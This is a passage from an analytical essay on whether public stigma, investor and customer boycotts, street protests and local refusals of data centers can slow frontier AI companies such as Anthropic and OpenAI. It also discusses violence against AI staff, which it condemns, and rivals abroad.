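These increases assume that investors refuse companies making up 27% of the stock market. A campaign against Anthropic alone would leave other investors fewer shares to absorb, but those shares might move more independently of the market, which would make them riskier to hold in large amounts. If Anthropic were 2% of the market and its correlation with the rest were 0.5, a boycott by half of all investors would add 0.09 points, or about $800 million a year.

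Advocates of stigma can point to a larger estimate by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that sin stocks returned somewhat over 3% a year more than comparable stocks. A penalty of 3 percentage points would cost Anthropic $27 billion a year, a third of its revenue. Later work by Blitz and Fabozzi suggests that the true penalty for tobacco may be close to zero, but their explanation is that cigarette makers are very profitable and grow slowly, which is not true of Anthropic.

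A growing company is also more exposed to a rise in the cost of capital, because most of its profits lie far in the future. In a standard formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the rate at which payouts grow. If a share will pay $3 next year, payouts grow 5% a year, and investors demand 8%, the share is worth $3 divided by 0.03, or $100. If investors demand 9% instead, it is worth $75, and the company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. A share whose payouts never grow would lose only 11% of its value. Tobacco companies rarely need to sell shares, whereas Anthropic has sold them repeatedly in 2026.

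But the full $9 billion would take years to build up. Only about $70 billion of the commitments is due in the next 12 months, and one percentage point on that is $700 million. The November sales brought in about $105 billion, more than enough to cover the $70 billion, though the company has many other expenses. Campaigners will have more influence when Anthropic next needs money, or when OpenAI goes public, which it does not plan to do until 2027.

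Customers could do more damage than investors. Mills reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use of its models fairly quickly, while some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Losing 11% of its revenue would cost the company as much as the extra percentage point on everything it has promised to spend. That loss could happen within months, and missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

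## Public acceptance of AI: protests, local refusals and foreign rivals

Frontier AI companies have kept their customers while much of the American public has turned against them. More than a billion people use AI. But in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, American voters sided against data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Social license includes customers, permits and political support, and an industry can lose one of these while keeping another.

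### The October walkout and other protests

On October 20, 2026, activists across 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions had launched in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes dozens of students taking part at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City.

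If a typical site drew 25 to 100 people, about 1,250 to 5,000 joined the walkout in total. Irreplaceable had invited people to repeat what the nuclear freeze movement did in 1982, when an estimated 1 million people marched in New York.

Other protests were small too. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people outside a software conference on September 17, nine days after Coxon's resignation. Pak (2026) reports in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* that about 50 people gathered at Google's New York offices in November to oppose AI in schools. Hundreds had protested outside Google DeepMind in London that February, during a march PauseAI helped organize.

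On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered on both coasts. *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (Kennedy and Lara, 2026) reports that police arrested about four of the more than 100 protesters at the San Francisco rally that Coxon joined. *Photos* (Malen, 2026) shows some of the protesters lined up against the front door of Anthropic's headquarters, with demands that included a ban on AI.

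In New York, police arrested at least four people who rushed to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*. The protesters there talked more about money, warning that insiders would cash out while teachers' and firefighters' pension funds, which buy shares more slowly, would bear the losses if AI proved to be a bubble. They also objected to Anthropic's military work. Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, lists climate groups, socialists and AIDS activists among those present.

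The street protests of 2026 probably did more to attract reporters than to shame anyone inside the AI companies. An engineer can easily ignore two dozen strangers on the sidewalk. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven had more influence because they worked alongside the people they were criticizing.

### How Irreplaceable expects to win

Irreplaceable wants a federal law and does not expect to stop AI companies by shaming them. Its *Our Plan* sets out a timetable for getting the law passed.

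- **2026:** recruit people who are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children.
- **2027:** form a coalition of unions, parents, nurses, clergy, climate campaigners and others that agrees on a federal agenda.
- **2028:** make support in the elections conditional on candidates endorsing "a say, a stake, and a slowdown".
- **2029:** press a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days.
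- **January 1, 2030:** have binding rules in force, including "a legal wall" against AI that puts people and the planet at risk.

Under this plan, politicians who side with the industry can expect hundreds of angry constituents at every town hall. Miller instead wants public anger to reach researchers directly, because he expects legislation to come too late. The dates support his worry, since Coxon warned that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, and Irreplaceable's rules would take effect around then even if everything went to plan.

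The two approaches also call for different treatment of the companies' staff. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* promoted the walkout by quoting Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Evan Hubinger on the dangers of AI. It also quoted Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI for five years, who thinks AI might kill everyone and wants to slow down. Their warnings are persuasive because they work at these companies, so a campaign that ostracized Gao and Hubinger would be attacking two of the people who best support its case.

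Irreplaceable's demands are also broad enough that Congress could satisfy many supporters without restricting frontier training. A law that compensated laid-off workers, protected children from chatbots and made data centers pay more for electricity would give people a say and a stake. Legislators could drop the slowdown, the part Miller and Elmore care about, in a compromise.

### Complaints that companies can answer

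The nonprofit Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments against AI in a randomized trial with 3,467 participants, to see which made people willing to act. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most without prompting, ranked much lower, and human extinction came last. Anger was more strongly linked to action than fear or anxiety was.

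People who say they are willing to act often don't, and the group studies protest in order to help protesters. Still, the result suggests that campaigners who worry mainly about extinction can recruit more people by talking about water and electricity. But companies can address those complaints by building their own power supplies or installing cooling systems that reuse water, and carry on training frontier models. The protesters at Google's New York offices were angry that schools switching off Google's AI features would also lose Google search, which Google could fix by changing a policy.

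Such remedies don't always work. On-site power plants that burn natural gas can provoke new opposition, and even efficient cooling can strain local water supplies at the scale of a large AI campus, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Lost jobs are harder to remedy, because customers buy AI partly to save on labor. But workers who are angry about this may not boycott AI. One mathematics and computer science student at the Purchase walkout was worried that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs graduates usually get. Someone in that position might well need to use AI to compete for the jobs that remain.

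Fear of extinction persuades some people to change their lives. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles a British astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI. But the trial suggests that few people will join her for the same reason.

### Where refusal has a cost

Data centers are the clearest case where losing public acceptance has hurt the AI industry. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

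| 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | Approximate value | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The total for the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched that for all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The second quarter's total was lower, but TechSpot notes that it covered more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch had started tracking in those months. Fortune (2026) reported that there were 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025.

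These figures somewhat overstate the damage. A delayed project may still open, and a company may build a blocked one in the next county. 10a Labs also sells the detailed reports, which are worth more to developers if the opposition looks serious. Uko (2026) points out in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment in data centers kept rising anyway.

State governments have also started to act. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and statewide moratoriums were proposed in 14 states. Maine's proposal failed by one vote in the state House. New York later adopted the first statewide moratorium, which covers new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and towns restricting data centers before anyone has proposed to build one there.

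The Next Web's *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (2026) reports that in the November elections, Edgewater, Florida, voted to put a ban in its city charter. In the same elections, residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Moral disapproval of AI is supposed to lower engineers' standing, but in Piqua the recall punished local politicians instead.

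The score of 40 out of 41 exaggerates the hostility, since towns that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote on them, and Ohio alone held 21 of the votes. Opinion polls avoid this problem. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In a Gallup poll earlier in the year, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, while only 53% objected to living near a nuclear power plant.

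Respondents to both polls answered about their own area. Someone who votes against a local data center can keep using ChatGPT, because the computers can be anywhere. The votes show that people don't want to live next to the industry, but not that they would give up its products. They also show little about whether people think it is wrong to work for OpenAI. Gallup's respondents mostly objected to the effects on water, energy, land, noise and air, and to the lack of community consent.

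### What the refusals could do to frontier AI companies

Texas will show how much this opposition can slow frontier development. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction. She campaigned for a moratorium that would last until Texas had new laws covering property rights, air, water and electricity. If legislators don't pass them in the session that ends in mid-2027, their next regular session is in 2029.

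Nexus Hubbard, one of the sites under construction in Texas, is a 6,400-megawatt project intended mostly for Anthropic. It would need about as much power as six large nuclear reactors produce. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned US capacity. Data centers in Texas could also become more expensive, because Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for them that is projected to cost the state almost $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

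Suppose a company plans to open 4 gigawatts of data centers a year, and local opposition delays half of each year's capacity by a year. In the first year, the company opens only 2 gigawatts. Every year after that, it opens 2 gigawatts on time and 2 left over from the year before, so it returns to its planned pace but stays six months behind schedule. To keep slowing the company down, opponents would have to delay a growing share of its projects or stop some of them for good.

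Even a six-month delay would be more than stigma has achieved through hiring or investment. Anthropic spends far more on computing than on payroll, so a shortage of electricity and buildings hurts it more than a few refused job offers. But this pressure comes from permits, ballots and moratoriums, which bind a company even if its engineers feel no shame.

### Whether opinion will split by party

Opposition to data centers has so far crossed party lines. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rejected them in the Gallup poll, and legislators from both parties have proposed moratoriums. News outlets with very different audiences described the November votes in similar terms. Fox Business' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) reported a growing backlash against the AI industry. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*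 (Mahoney, 2026), from a news site about Black communities, described a revolt driven by anger over utility costs and pollution.

This agreement could break down. President Trump has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", while Democrats who campaigned against the construction won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republican voters may come to see opposition to data centers as a Democratic cause. Most of the walkout's 18 partner organizations are also progressive groups, such as the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. If opposing AI comes to mean siding with them on climate and immigration, many conservatives will stay away. Kaj Sotala had warned Miller of the reverse, that progressives could stay away if opposing AI became a conservative cause.

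A partisan split would matter more for a federal law than for stigma. The law proposed in Irreplaceable would need enough votes in Congress, probably including 60 in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. But an AI engineer in San Francisco, where most people vote for Democrats, could feel a good deal of disapproval even if Republicans elsewhere approved of the work.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because it believed that a man formerly associated with the campaign group Stop AI wanted to hurt them, according to *Wired*. Security staff advised employees to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said that it had expelled the man after he attacked another member, and that it had already warned the police.

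On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man from Texas, and in June they were also looking for a young woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). New details about the man's mental health emerged when he appeared in court on July 8 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). PauseAI condemned the attack.

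Critics of moral condemnation worry that it encourages people like this. Someone who believes that a few thousand engineers are about to kill everyone's children may decide that attacking them is self-defense. Almost nobody will react that way, but a mass movement reaches many people. If a campaign convinced 10 million people and one in a million of them became violent, there would be ten attackers.

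Campaigners can answer that the claim comes from the companies themselves. Amodei has publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Hubinger thinks the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. If campaigners stopped speaking out, frightened people could still read these statements but would have fewer peaceful ways to act on them. An organized group can also set rules and expel people who break them, as Stop AI did. Two incidents are too few to show whether condemnation makes violence more or less likely.

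What campaigners say about individuals probably matters more than how they describe the danger. Angry people can respond to a demand for a law by calling a legislator, but a list of engineers who deserve contempt gives them individuals to target. Elmore's refusal to be friends with AI company employees harms nobody. But an engineer who gets one angry message from each of a thousand people is being harassed, even if none of the messages is a threat. The result would be much the same if landlords and partners turned AI researchers away, as Miller forecasts.

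Violence would also damage the campaign. In August 1970, four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed the University of Wisconsin building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the center. Attacks on AI staff could kill bystanders too, and would give companies a reason to treat every critic as a security risk. They could frighten employees into hiding their badges without persuading them that their work is wrong, and Ashforth and Kreiner's theory suggests that an outside threat would draw colleagues closer together.

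### Attitudes and rivals abroad

Stigma in the United States has little effect on people in countries where AI is popular. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. They may also be careful about criticizing a technology that their government promotes. But these biases probably can't account for a gap of 44 percentage points.

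The Gulf states look similar to China. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that about three in five people in emerging economies, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. Neither the Gulf states nor China lets citizens block a data center by vote.

Chinese officials sometimes give in to local protest. In 2007, residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the government moved it to a poorer area down the coast. The plant opened there and had explosions in 2013 and 2015.

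The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months. In the example above, local opposition delayed an American company by six months, which could use up much of that lead. But Chinese companies face a shortage too, because US export rules have restricted the advanced chips they can buy since 2022. Miller and Elmore don't see a smaller American lead as a reason to race, because they expect a superintelligence to be just as deadly whoever builds it. The lead matters much more to Alexander, whose fallback plan depends on careful companies being far enough ahead to stop in time.

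Some of the work could also move abroad, for example to the Gulf states, which have money, energy and few obstacles to construction. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Local opposition did not drive them there, because most of the American refusals came later, but it would make the next such project more attractive. The US government can partly control how much moves, because the most advanced AI chips come from American companies and need export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

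Export licenses cannot keep researchers in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. If Americans made AI work shameful, some of the Chinese researchers could go home, where the work is respected. Mild disapproval is unlikely to send many of them back, because they would give up high American salaries.

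Opposition to data centers has begun to spread abroad, with campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center in the Dutch town of Zeewolde and withdrew the plan in 2022 after a party that opposed it won the local elections. But these campaigns are strongest in democracies, and they concern the same local burdens as the American ones.

Campaigners who want to restrain Chinese companies will probably have to work through governments. The United States could offer to limit its frontier companies if China did the same, and each side could monitor whether the other complied. Campaigners can't make Beijing a comparable offer because they can't guarantee that American engineers will remain ashamed of building frontier AI.
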